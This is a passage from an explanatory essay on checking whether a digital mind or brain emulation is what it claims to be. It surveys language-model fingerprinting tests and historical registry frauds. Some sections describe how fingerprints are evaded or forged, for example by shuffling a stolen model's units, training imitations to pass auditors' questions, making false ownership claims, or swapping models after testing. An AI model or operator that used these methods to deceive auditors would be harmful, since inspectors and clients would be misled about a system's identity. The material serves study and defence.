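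If the scanner consumed the whole brain and nobody kept any tissue, the company's images are the main evidence left. A hospital scan from the engineer's lifetime could help a little. It would show the folds of her brain, which differ from person to person, and the company's images should match them. But a forger with a copy of the hospital scan could make false images that fit it. Signing the scan when it is made would give later inspectors stronger evidence.

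Even if the brain tissue is perfectly preserved, the emulation may no longer match it. An emulation that has been running for ten years should have formed new memories, which will have changed its connections. Its operator may also have merged similar neurons to save computing power, or edited out a phobia.

Yad and Nabila's models suggest how quickly such changes could matter. They moved trained settings from one version of the compass circuit to another and then readjusted about 30 values. When the two versions came from the same fly and differed only in how software had filtered the connections, this cut the typical error from 45 degrees to 8. When they differed in how software had detected the synapses, the error was still 61 degrees, about the same as the 57 degrees after a move to a different fly's wiring. Past a certain amount of change, an inspector may be unable to tell from a copy's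 performance whether it is an altered copy of the right brain or a copy of the wrong one. The inspector would need the original, unedited file and a record of every later change, both of which an owner trying to hide an emulation would have good reason to delete.

For a distilled mind, a mismatch would correctly show that it isn't an emulation, but would give no hint that its teacher was one.

A forger might also submit a synthetic connectome, a wiring map that did not come from a brain. The software behind the Brain Emulation Challenge already produces virtual tissue and matching microscope data, though at a far smaller scale than a human brain. Researchers can make invented wiring more realistic. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a model of the cortex whose connections were rearranged to match electron microscopy findings about which cells inhibitory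 neurons target. A forger could similarly adjust a fake to match every statistic that inspectors were known to check. If a fake failed because it had too few two-way connections, the forger could correct the number in the next version.

Invented wiring would not talk like the engineer by itself, so a forger might attach a language model to do the talking. An inspector could expose this by scrambling the wiring, because the mind would still talk like her. A more careful forger would train the synthetic brain itself on her letters, as Cho and colleagues trained a fly's wiring to add. That mind could have human cell types and plausible statistics, and it would lose its stories when scrambled. It would still fail the tissue test, because nobody could produce a piece of the engineer's brain with the same wiring. The forger's best answer would be that no tissue was left after the scan, which might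 also be true for an honest donor.

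## Model fingerprints as tests of descent

If nobody kept any of the engineer's brain tissue, an official could still compare the disputed mind with another digital mind whose origin is already verified. Suppose an official register holds a copy of a genuine emulation of her, and the consulting firm says its mind is a licensed copy of that emulation with some extra training in bridge inspection. The official then has to test whether one program descends from another, which is much easier than testing whether a program came from a brain.

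AI developers already face this task. Anyone can download an open-weight language model (one whose learned numbers, or weights, are public), train it a little more and release it under a new name. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts nearly three million repositories and that over 60% of its models are listed without a parent model. In July 2025 an anonymous group announced that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation between unrelated models is usually between about 0.3 and 0.7. Researchers call such a measurable pattern a fingerprint. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, and the dispute took place in the press, with no neutral body able to repeat the analysis.

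### Derived or independent

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, ask whether a suspect model was derived from a given base model through later processing or trained from scratch. Later processing includes fine-tuning (further training on new material) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). A useful fingerprint must survive such changes, so that the test doesn't miss real descendants, and must not turn up in unrelated models, which would lead to accusations against innocent developers.

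A stricter version comes from Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the two models. The null hypothesis is that they are statistically independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Developers fill a new network with random numbers before training it, and Zhu and colleagues treat only those starting numbers as random. Two models with separate random starts therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned from the other's answers. Under this definition, a distilled mind is independent of the emulation that taught it, so an official who received the result "independent" could be examining a mind trained entirely on the engineer's answers.

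### A test on weights

The layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, simple elements that each combine incoming numbers using their own weights. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Renumbering them, and moving each unit's weights along with it, leaves every answer the same. The test of Zhu and colleagues exploits this:

1. Measure how similar model A's weights are to model B's.
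2. Make a shuffled copy of A by renumbering its hidden units at random.
3. Measure how similar the shuffled copy is to B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T shuffled copies, then calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1).

If somebody made model B by fine-tuning model A, unit 4,017 in B still resembles unit 4,017 in A, and shuffling A's units destroys the resemblance. If the models had separate random starts, A's original order is unrelated to B's, so A is equally likely to rank anywhere among its shuffled copies in resemblance to B. With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which independent models would reach on average only once in 100 comparisons. The test gave 0.01 for Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna 1.5, and 0.98 for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which had a separate random start.

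A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the units in each pair have the same number. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture. The p-values for all 69 related pairs were extremely small, often below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the descendants, Llemma, had further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training.

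The test also found no clear sign of descent between two models that the researchers trained separately on the same data, with different random starts and data orders. They compared the models at four stages of training using four tests, and the 16 results ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. However, training stopped at 18 billion tokens (word fragments), less than 1% of what Llama 2 received, so this is better evidence about models early in training than about finished ones.

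A copier could defeat the basic test by shuffling the stolen model's units before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs up the two models' units by their activity, separately in two linked parts of each layer, and then checks whether the two pairings agree. This test lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, but it separated related from unrelated models just as well, even after the researchers had retrained any one layer from scratch. It can also locate the shared parts, and it identified which layers of one Llama model Meta had used to build a smaller one.

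Checking a model's weights doesn't require copying the whole model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes, always sampling the same positions. In a trial on 15 public models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The tool can also return no verdict, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

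Some of this should carry over to emulations. An emulation's file would contain numbered neurons, and renumbering them would not change its behaviour, so an inspector could run the same calculation. But the numbering might not be arbitrary, as it is for hidden units, because scanning software might number neurons from the front of the brain to the back. Neuron 5,000,000 could then lie in roughly the same place in the engineer's emulation and in her business partner's, and two unrelated people would look related. To avoid this, an inspector could try shuffling neurons only within one region and cell type. This fix is conjectural and would depend on knowing how much human wiring varies within those groups.

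A match also would not show which mind came first. Zhu and colleagues count two models as related if both descend from a third, and two emulations built from separate reconstructions of the engineer's brain should match in the same way.

### A test on answers

The consulting firm might refuse to hand over its files, leaving the official with only the mind's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests language models in this situation by looking for inherited mistakes. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out who copied from whom by the variants that copies share. A peculiar wrong answer is better evidence of descent than a correct answer, which is weak evidence because many models give it.

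The method has four steps:

1. Put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the source model, each four times, moving the options round so that every option appears once in every position.
2. Keep a question only if the source chooses the same wrong option at least three times out of four, gives it on average at least as much probability as any alternative, and an unrelated model chooses it no more than once.
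3. Rank the remaining questions, favouring wrong answers that the source prefers strongly and the unrelated model rarely gives, and keep the top 40.
4. Put those 40 questions to the suspect in all four arrangements. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the source's mistake.

In one illustration using Qwen-2.5-7B, a fine-tuned descendant agreed with the source model on 39 of the 40 chosen questions, and an unrelated model agreed on 10. On 40 questions picked at random, the descendant agreed on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

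The main trial covered 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs matched by mistake, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. If nobody is cheating, a match at that threshold multiplies the odds of descent by about 88. Stemma's AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair) was 0.967, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

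Two older methods did far worse in Stemma's trial, with AUCs of 0.556 and 0.516, little better than guessing, although both had performed well in their developers' own tests. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then check whether the suspect model's tokens match those of its supposed parent more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parent-descendant pairs the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of true descendants. Hu and colleagues search for prompts on which the base model gives one randomly chosen word a slightly higher probability than another, and check whether the suspect model ranks the two words the same way. On five base models and 693 altered versions, they report high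 detection rates and almost no false matches.

Much of the difference came from the format of the questions. The trial often compared a source given plain text with a suspect given the same text inside a chat template, which adds its own instructions. When every model received plain text, the method of Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, though Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% false-match rate. An official comparing two emulations would also need to question them under the same conditions. A true copy might not match if one emulation typed its answers in a quiet room and the other spoke to a hostile lawyer.

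An official might also have many registered emulations to consider instead of one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, produce a list of possible ancestors designed to contain all the true ones with a chosen probability. If M* is the set of true ancestors and M̂ the list, the target is

Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the acceptable risk of missing an ancestor. The procedure measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's on a large set of prompts. It then shuffles the distances among the candidates, prompt by prompt, to see how close the nearest candidate would come by chance. If the real nearest candidate is significantly closer than that, it goes on the list and the test starts again without it. The process stops when no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with α = 0.05, where two of 50 candidates were true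 ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and had an average length of 2.1.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of many independently chosen prompts, and it covers the error of leaving out a true ancestor. A false claimant would benefit from the other error, being listed as a descendant of the engineer when it is not one. Qiu and colleagues show that the list will be exactly right if every true ancestor is clearly closer to the suspect than every unrelated model, but an imitator would try to remove that gap. The procedure also needs unrelated minds for comparison, so it could not assess a claim of descent from the only emulation in existence.

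An emulation may answer less consistently than a language model because it could get tired or remember the previous test. People in Park and colleagues' study did not always repeat their survey answers two weeks later, so two honest copies of one person might also disagree. Choosing questions that the registered emulation answers consistently would help. Nobody knows how many stable and unusual mistakes a typical person makes, or how long copies with separate lives would keep sharing them.

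### Shared data can look like descent

Two models can answer alike because they learned from the same material. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the size of this effect in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 language models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens as calculated near the end of each network. The similarity of two models on a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 have 13 tokens in common, the similarity is 13/27, or 0.48.

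| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average similarity | After correcting for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, separate training | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its own base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same model family, usually different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

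Models that shared training data but no weights were, on average, more similar to each other than fine-tuned models were to their base models. An official who took 0.39 as the typical score of a descendant would also accept the separately trained models as descendants.

The ranking of the top two rows is uncertain because each has only three pairs and the correction for shared vocabulary almost closes the gap. The fine-tuned pairs scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, and in all three the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained another developer's model on material from its own R1 model. Milder changes lowered the scores much less. Two Qwen models scored 0.76 and 0.81 against versions of themselves that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, well above any of the separately trained pairs. A lightly altered copy should therefore be distinguishable from a model that only shares its data, but a heavily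 retrained copy may not be.

The evidence that shared data produces similarity is stronger. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, with models from other projects trained on the same collection. On the corrected scale, using the models' final outputs, a model from a separate project by the same organisation scored 0.43, as did models with a completely different architecture. Models from another company, which divided text into tokens differently, scored 0.35. Pairs with no known relationship scored 0.15. Two Pythia models already scored 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when they could answer hardly any of the factual prompts, so they had apparently picked up the same habits before learning many facts.

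Distillation, the other way of sharing data, is harder to detect from answers. Wu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher of several students and recorded how often each model's most likely first token matched the teacher's. A Llama model matched it 69% of the time before distillation and 79% afterwards, although teacher and student shared no weights. But two Qwen3 models that were not students matched it 86% of the time, more than any student did. The researchers attribute this to similar training data at Chinese laboratories. Comparing a model before and after distillation revealed the teacher's influence, but ranking models by their resemblance to the teacher would have picked out the wrong ones.

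If the consulting firm's mind answers very much like the registered emulation, it could be a copy, a distilled mind taught by the emulation, or an imitation built from the same letters and lectures that shaped the emulation's best-known opinions. Comparing the two minds' weights would help inspectors distinguish these possibilities. The next table extrapolates from language models and assumes that nobody is forging a match and that inspectors have solved the numbering problem for neurons.

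| The mind under examination | Comparison of wiring and weights | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent copy of the registered emulation | Match | Match |
| Copy after years of separate experience | Probably a match | Weaker match |
| Distilled mind taught by the emulation | No match | Probably a match |
| Imitation trained on the engineer's archive | No match | Possible match |
| Emulation of her business partner | No match | Some resemblance, from a shared profession |

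If the product matched the emulation in its answers but not in its wiring, that would suggest distillation or imitation, though it would not show which. Bin Adil and Aamir state that checks on weights cannot detect distillation. To learn whether the firm had used the emulation as a teacher, the official would need evidence of how the firm trained its product.

Checks on weights work better for blends. Developers often merge several fine-tuned versions of one model by averaging their weights. If x₁ and x₂ are samples of the parents' weights and y is the matching sample from the merged model, then y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with a₁ + a₂ = 1. Bin Adil and Aamir solve for the proportions, and in one merge with a published recipe their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The method requires parents whose units correspond because they share a base model. Two copies of the engineer that had lived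 apart for a year would meet that condition, so an inspector might be able to tell how much of each had gone into a blend. The engineer's neurons would not correspond one to one with her business partner's. A hybrid of the two might keep whole regions from each, so a test that locates shared parts would suit it better.

### Claimants who want to match

Nearly all of these tests assume that someone has copied a model and denies it, as when a start-up presents another company's model as its own work. An owner who hides an emulation among ordinary software is also concealing its origin, so the tests suit that case fairly well. An inspector could compare commercial AI systems with a register of known emulations, provided that the register included the hidden emulation or a close copy of it.

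Such a search would need a second stage. Suppose 50 hidden emulations are running among 100,000 systems, and a test of the systems' answers performs as Stemma did, with 87.8% detection and 1% false matches. It would find about 44 of the 50 but also flag about 1,000 other systems. The inspector could then demand the flagged systems' files and compare weights, which would rule out most of the false matches.

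Someone falsely claiming to run a copy of the engineer, by contrast, wants the test to find a match and may design the mind to produce one. Developers have mostly measured how hard their fingerprints are to remove, but a fingerprint that is hard to remove may still be easy to imitate. Stemma's trials, for instance, assumed that nobody had adjusted the suspect in response to the test. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues warn that people could misuse Stemma to support false claims of provenance, and they advise against relying on its scores alone.

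Sellers of AI services already make false claims about which model they provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. The study found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested 24 of the models sold by three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow ones. The paper treats a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and adds that a service could pass the check and change its model later. A firm could likewise submit a genuine emulation for testing and later give its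 clients a cheaper imitation.

The sellers in that study do not seem to have tried to forge fingerprints. To see whether forgery could work, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained weak models to resemble stronger ones on the kinds of question auditors ask. An imitation passed one published fingerprint test slightly more often than the genuine model did. Imitations usually did much worse on two other tests, and imitating a model from a different family sometimes failed completely. The weak models remained about as weak as before at ordinary tasks. The researchers also prove, for a simplified case, that light retraining cannot make a smaller model match a larger one on everything, but an imitation only has to match on the limited range of questions that an auditor's budget allows.

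A forger imitating the engineer would have an easier task in one respect, because the forger could use a large, expensive model. A successful origin claim could be worth far more than a software subscription. Officials could make forgery harder by drawing questions from a large secret collection and changing them often. They could also test whether the mind can do difficult work that the registered emulation does well. Such a test would have exposed the weak models, which performed poorly even on ordinary tasks.

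False claims can also come from whoever controls the supposed parent. Suppose the engineer's brother controls the registered emulation and accuses a rival firm of running an unlicensed copy, when the firm trained its own system from scratch. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that dishonest accusers could pass every ownership test it evaluated, and could successfully claim the model behind an Amazon image-recognition service. In those tests, the accuser supplies the questions on which a judge compares the two models, and can choose ones on which independently built models will also match. Requiring the accuser to file securely dated evidence before the other model existed did not prevent this. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found existing fingerprints vulnerable to false claims, and proposes a targeted fingerprint as a defence. Most of this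 work concerns image classifiers, so its success rates may not apply to language models, let alone emulations. However, the procedure would still have the same weakness if a court let the brother choose the questions.

The judge also has to decide how much similarity counts as a match. Liu and colleagues describe training several independent models and setting the threshold at the highest score among them. This makes false claims easy, because another independent model may score slightly higher. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among known copies makes false claims harder but lets altered copies go undetected. Officials should prefer the higher threshold when a match would give a claimant rights. The lower one suits a search for hidden emulations, if a second check follows.

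Access to both models' weights gives a judge better protection. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers someone who seeks undeserved credit by claiming another developer's model as a descendant. They may present a genuine relative, such as the model's grandparent, as its parent. An authority with legal access to both sets of weights could reject the claim if the two models are not as close as a parent and child should be.

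Even a comparison of weights can mislead if the claimant has a stolen copy of the genuine emulation. The claimant could put part of that copy inside an imitation and leave it idle, and the comparison would find an authentic match. An inspector who located the shared parts could scramble them and repeat the interview to see whether the answers change.

### The need for a verified original

A fingerprint can link one digital mind to another, but not to a brain. Suppose a scanning company registered a network trained on an engineer's letters as an emulation of her brain. Every later copy would correctly match the registered network, perhaps with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, but all of them would descend from an imitation. The p-value measures only how unlikely the resemblance between two files would be if they were independent.

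Inspectors therefore need to link at least one emulation of each donor to the brain by some other means, such as the tissue comparison, before fingerprints can help them check origin. Once they have done this for the registered emulation, a weight match can extend the link to a copy with little extra work. One tissue test might then serve for 10,000 copies, but an error in it would affect all of them.

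The registrar would also have to decide what to keep. A complete file would allow the best comparisons, but it would be a stored person whom anybody with access could run, and a forger who stole it could train an imitation against it. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints suggest an alternative. Each is about 1.5 megabytes of statistics and scattered samples, far too little to rebuild the model. If a similar sample were enough to recognise an emulation, the registrar could identify the engineer's copies without holding a working copy of her. The sample would have to come from the same file that passed the tissue test, or later matches would again show only descent from a mind that nobody had checked.

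## How identity papers and pedigrees have been falsified

Every check on a digital mind's origin depends on enrolment, the first entry of an individual into a register. No register of digital minds exists yet, but people have long cheated the registers of citizens, racehorses and works of art. Some made a false first entry, while others swapped the individual or tampered with the files after a true one. Scientists have also mislabelled living cells by mistake for decades.

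### Genuine passports, false identities

Americans applying for a passport usually prove their citizenship with a birth certificate. Investigators call it a "breeder document" because its holder can use it to get others, such as a Social Security card, a driving licence and eventually a passport. *Birth Certificate Fraud* (2000), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, explains that a certificate proves only that a birth took place and was recorded. Nothing ties it to its holder, so an impostor may not need to forge anything. Passport staff told the inspectors that 85% of the birth certificate fraud they encountered involved genuine certificates held by impostors, and staff at a federal intelligence centre in El Paso put the figure at 90%. The true share could be higher, since this kind of fraud is the hardest to detect.

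Genuine birth certificates were easy to get. More than 6,400 offices issued them, and in over a dozen states almost anyone who knew a person's name and date of birth could buy a copy. Of the 52 main record offices that served walk-in customers, only 30 asked for identification. Welfare staff in one agency called children who existed only as certificates "paper babies".

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the passport system. Its report *Department Of State* (2009) describes how one investigator applied four times under four names, with counterfeit New York birth certificates, and received four genuine passports. One application used the Social Security number of a man who had died in 1965. Another used the number of a fictitious five-year-old, although the investigator gave his age as 53. Clerks compared the forms with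 the supporting documents line by line, but GAO had prepared them so that all the details matched.

In a second round, GAO submitted seven fraudulent passport applications, and the State Department issued passports for five. Government Executive's *GAO sting shows passport fraud remains a problem* (2010) reports that officials did not notice that several applications had photographs of the same investigator, and did not check the papers against databases they later used to catch GAO's other attempts.

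The tests show what a prepared forger could do, but not how often anyone does it. GAO's *State Department* (2014) reviewed about 28 million passports and found some suspicious cases but no pervasive fraud. It looked for signs such as wrong Social Security numbers and the details of dead people or prisoners. An impostor who used the identity of a living person with a clean record might show none of these signs.

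According to the National Crime Agency (2023), a British gang paid people, often with drink or drug problems, for their expired passports and then applied for new ones with photographs of criminals who looked similar. It paid others to countersign the forms. The BBC's *Fraudsters jailed for selling fake passports to fugitive criminals* reports that Anthony Beard, who ran the applications, may have supplied 108 passports over 20 years. He charged up to £20,000 for each, while the person whose identity he used might receive £100.

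A certificate stating that a company had scanned the engineer's brain would be a breeder document too. It could be genuine in every detail and still be attached to the wrong mind, and a living donor might sell the use of their name as cheaply as Beard's lenders did. A register should therefore enrol the mind itself, by recording a fingerprint of the file that passed the tissue test. It should also compare each new entry with all existing entries, as passport officials could have done with the investigator's face.

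### Paper sons

From 1882 to 1943, American law barred most immigrants from China, but it could not keep out American citizens. In 1898 the Supreme Court confirmed that Chinese people born in the United States were citizens. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 destroyed the city's birth records, so a Chinese man could say he had been born there and officials could not check. Once he had citizenship, he could visit China and report on his return that his wife had given birth to a son. Each reported son created a "slot", which the man could use for a real child or sell to another family. The immigrants who filled these slots under false names called themselves paper sons.

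People at the time could see that many of the claims were false. According to the California Migration Museum's *Paper Sons*, a common calculation was that every Chinese woman in California before 1906 would have needed 600 sons for all the claims to be true. But officials could not tell from the total which men were lying. Historians' most cautious estimate is that at least a quarter of the more than 300,000 Chinese arrivals recorded in the exclusion period were unauthorised, and some inspectors put the share at 90%.

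Without records, officials relied on interviews. Lai's *Beating the INS*, a historical essay on the immigration station at Angel Island in San Francisco Bay, describes how two inspectors questioned an applicant and then compared his answers with those of his supposed relatives. They might ask how many steps led to his front door, who lived in the third house in the second row of his village, or where his family kept the rice. A different interpreter attended each session to prevent collusion. A typical case lasted two or three days.

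Applicants studied coaching books for months and threw them overboard before landing. Prologue Magazine's *A Chinese Exclusion Act Coaching Book* (2008) describes a rare surviving example, found in an immigration file. If an interviewer asked an unexpected question, kitchen workers at the station could smuggle in the right answer from Chinatown. Real sons studied too, because the interviews mainly tested whether a family had agreed on its story, and a real son could fail by forgetting the layout of his own village.

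Some impostors failed. DocsTeach's *Affidavit of Ngim Ah Oy Filed with the United States Consulate* describes a woman whose answers over three days differed from those of the man posing as her father. Officials detained her for 20 months and deported her in 1940. She returned in 1947, this time posing as a war bride.

The false entries stayed on record after the law ended. One paper son who served in the navy in the Second World War gave up a $10,000 life insurance policy because the beneficiary on his papers was his paper mother. In 1956 the immigration service began a "confession" programme, under which immigrants could admit their false identities and apply to stay legally. They had to say which members of their paper families were real, which exposed other people. Immigration History's *Chinese Confession Program (1956-1965)* quotes the historian Madeline Hsu as saying that 11,336 people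 had confessed by 1965 and implicated 19,124 others. Together they made up about 13% of the Chinese American population. Most people were able to stay whether or not they confessed, but the government used false papers as grounds to deport a few leftists and labour organisers. The Social Security Administration's *Chinese Confession Cases*, revised in 2001, still told staff to consider the confessions before trusting an arrival record as evidence of someone's age.

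A register of digital minds could lose its early records, as San Francisco did, and replacing them with testimony could allow the same fraud. The register should keep copies in several places and mark each entry with the kind of evidence behind it, so that no one mistakes an entry rebuilt from a company's sworn statement for one based on tissue. In 2000, inspectors from the US health department found that some states accepted late birth registrations on a sworn statement alone and often did not mark them as such.

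Confession would also be harder for digital minds. A paper son who confessed might expose a dozen relatives, but one copy of a falsely registered mind could expose 10,000 others that share its scan record. Few would come forward unless the offer also protected the copies they implicated.

### A substitute racehorse

On 29 March 1982 a two-year-old racehorse called Flockton Grey was due to run his first race, at Leicester. His owner, Ken Richardson, and his trainer, Stephen Wiles, had bet £20,000 on him across several betting shops, at odds of around 10 to 1. They sent Good Hand, a three-year-old, in his place. Under racing's usual scale, a three-year-old would have carried 47 pounds more than his younger rivals at that time of year. Good Hand carried the same weight as them and won by twenty lengths.

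Flockton Grey's papers were in order, but the fraud briefly succeeded because nobody had checked that the horse at the racecourse was the one in the papers. The bookmakers found the winning margin suspicious and refused to pay. Photographs of the race showed teeth too developed for a two-year-old, and the course vet had noted a scar on the winner's foreleg. Investigators found the real Flockton Grey, confirmed his identity with blood tests, and saw that he had no scar. A court convicted Richardson in 1984, and the racing authorities banned him for 25 years.

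The horse might not have been investigated if it had won by only a neck. Similarly, a consulting firm that swapped the engineer's registered emulation for a cheaper network could avoid suspicion by keeping the network's work good but unremarkable. The register's keepers would therefore need to confirm which program is running whenever something depends on it, such as a vote or a contract. Someone should also record routine details of each appearance, as the racecourse vet did, because investigators may need them long after the mind has gone.

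### Forged papers in real archives

John Drewe sold forged modern paintings in London from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, and his main skill was forging their histories. The painter John Myatt produced more than 200 works for him in the styles of artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson. Myatt used household paint, and in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (2003), Beth Houghton, then head of the Tate gallery's library and archive, calls his technical standards sloppy. One expert on Nicholson doubted one of the paintings but decided he must be wrong when he saw its paperwork.

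Drewe began by photocopying forged bills of sale. He would obtain a dealer's old letterhead from an archive, type a bill of sale on a typewriter of the right age, paste in an image of the archive's stamp and copy the result. A buyer could expose the forgery by asking the archive for the original, so Drewe also put forgeries in the archives. He gave the Tate Archive £20,000 for cataloguing, which won him goodwill and could speed up his access to useful papers. Houghton reports that Drewe inserted a photograph of a forged Giacometti into an album of works handled by a real gallery while a member of staff sat a few feet away in the reading room. He also replaced old exhibition catalogues with forged versions that listed Myatt's paintings.

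The staff were watching for theft, so when they could not find the originals of some of Drewe's photocopies, they first suspected theft or misfiling. They realised only later that the documents had never been there. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes how staff at another archive, the National Art Library, found a second copy of a catalogue that Drewe had replaced, which helped to expose him. The original listed one Giacometti and had no pictures, while Drewe's version listed three and illustrated one of Myatt's. Drewe had rusted the staples and stained the pages to make his version look old. He went to prison in 1999, but only about 70 of the paintings have been found.

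If a scanning company paid for part of a register of digital minds, as Drewe paid for cataloguing, its employees might gain similar access. They could then insert a scan record backdated by ten years, and an inspector checking the company's papers would find a matching "original". The register should permanently show every addition and change, and an independent body should hold a second copy that the register's keeper cannot alter. Signed digital records could do much of this automatically, but they would not detect an entry that was false when the company submitted it.

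### Mislabelled cells

Scientists can copy a cell line much as a company could copy a digital mind. A cell line is a population of cells, descended from one donor's sample, that laboratories keep growing and share. The best known, HeLa, comes from a tumour sample that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in Baltimore in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. The label on the flask stays the same, so scientists unknowingly send colleagues the wrong cells.

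In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 18 supposedly separate human cell lines shared an enzyme variant with HeLa. The variant occurs almost only in people of African descent, but some of the recorded donors were white. In 1999 Roderick MacLeod and colleagues at Germany's national cell bank found that 45 of 252 newly deposited human tumour lines, or 18%, were really other lines. In 2017 Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman counted 32,755 research papers that had used misidentified cells. An international committee's register now lists more than 500 false lines.

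The standard test is a DNA profile. It measures short repeated stretches of DNA whose lengths differ between people, and compares them with a reference profile:

match = variants shared with the reference ÷ variants in the tested culture

If a culture has 16 variants and 14 appear in the reference, the match is 87.5%. Laboratories generally treat 80% or more as evidence of the same donor. The threshold is below 100% because cancer cells lose and rearrange DNA as they grow. Journals such as the *International Journal of Cancer* came to require a DNA profile before publishing work on human cell lines.

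The reference that a sample is checked against can itself be wrong. For years researchers used a cell line called MDA-MB-435 to study breast cancer, although its DNA profile matched M14, a line from a man with melanoma. One of the two had to be mislabelled, but the match could not show which. In 2018, Christopher Korch and colleagues showed that M14 was authentic, using blood serum from the melanoma patient and M14 cells frozen in December 1975, before anyone had established MDA-MB-435.

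Laboratories that held copies of the engineer could make the same kind of mistake. A technician might restore the wrong backup, or save the business partner's file under the engineer's name, and later copies would carry the wrong label. The register should require a fresh comparison whenever a copy changes hands, and also at set intervals. The comparison should use the earliest sealed file, because a recent copy may already contain the error, and the tissue should be kept as a final reference.

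### From breeders' word to DNA

Horse registries have long tried to verify descent. James Weatherby published his first collection of British racehorse pedigrees in 1791, but it was incomplete and full of errors. The first volume of the *General Stud Book* followed in 1793 and was revised repeatedly over the next century. Such books depended on breeders to report each foal's parents. A breeder could lie to raise a foal's price, or not know that the wrong stallion had mated with the mare.

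Blood typing gave registries a way to check a foal's recorded parents. A foal inherits its blood markers from its parents, so if it has one that neither recorded parent carries, at least one of them must be wrong. Ann Bowling, a geneticist at the University of California, Davis, helped develop such tests in the 1980s, and many registries adopted them. DNA tests followed in the 1990s. Both kinds of test work by ruling parents out, so a foal that passes could still have a different father with the same markers, such as a close relative of the recorded one. Some foals with correctly recorded parents also fail. Bowling studied chimerism, a condition in which one animal carries cells of two genetic types, and found that it could produce inconsistent parentage results.

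Bowling also compared pedigrees with mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring. The American registry's records for Arabian horses were generally reliable from the time the horses reached the country, but claims about their desert ancestors were less reliable. Breeders had assigned imported mares to traditional family strains, but some mares assigned to the same strain were unrelated, and some assigned to different strains were distantly related.

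Even a small error rate adds up over a long pedigree. If breeders misreported the mother of one foal in 100, the chance that a recorded female line was right for 20 generations would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At five errors in 100, it would be 36%. Testing the parentage of new foals prevents new errors but doesn't correct old ones, because a foal whose parents are correctly recorded will pass even if its great-great-grandmother was recorded wrongly.

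Tests on surviving animals can sometimes help to correct a register. Bowling used parentage tests to reconstruct the herd book for captive Przewalski's horses, a rare wild type, at Askania Nova in Ukraine. These tests cannot verify a founder that left no tissue and too few known descendants.

A register of digital minds would probably start with the same gap. Companies might run emulations for years before anyone agreed on a tissue test, and by then some donors' brains would be gone. The registrar could let these minds keep their status but should mark them as unverified founders and pass the mark to every copy, because a copy's match to its founder doesn't show that the founder came from a human brain.

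### Exact copies and no DNA

A digital mind has no DNA. A horse has nearly the same DNA in almost every cell, training doesn't change it, and the owner cannot replace it with another horse's. An emulation's wiring is the nearest equivalent, but experience changes it and anyone who controls the file can edit it. Richardson could not give Good Hand the teeth of a two-year-old, but the owner of a digital mind could alter any feature that inspectors were known to examine.

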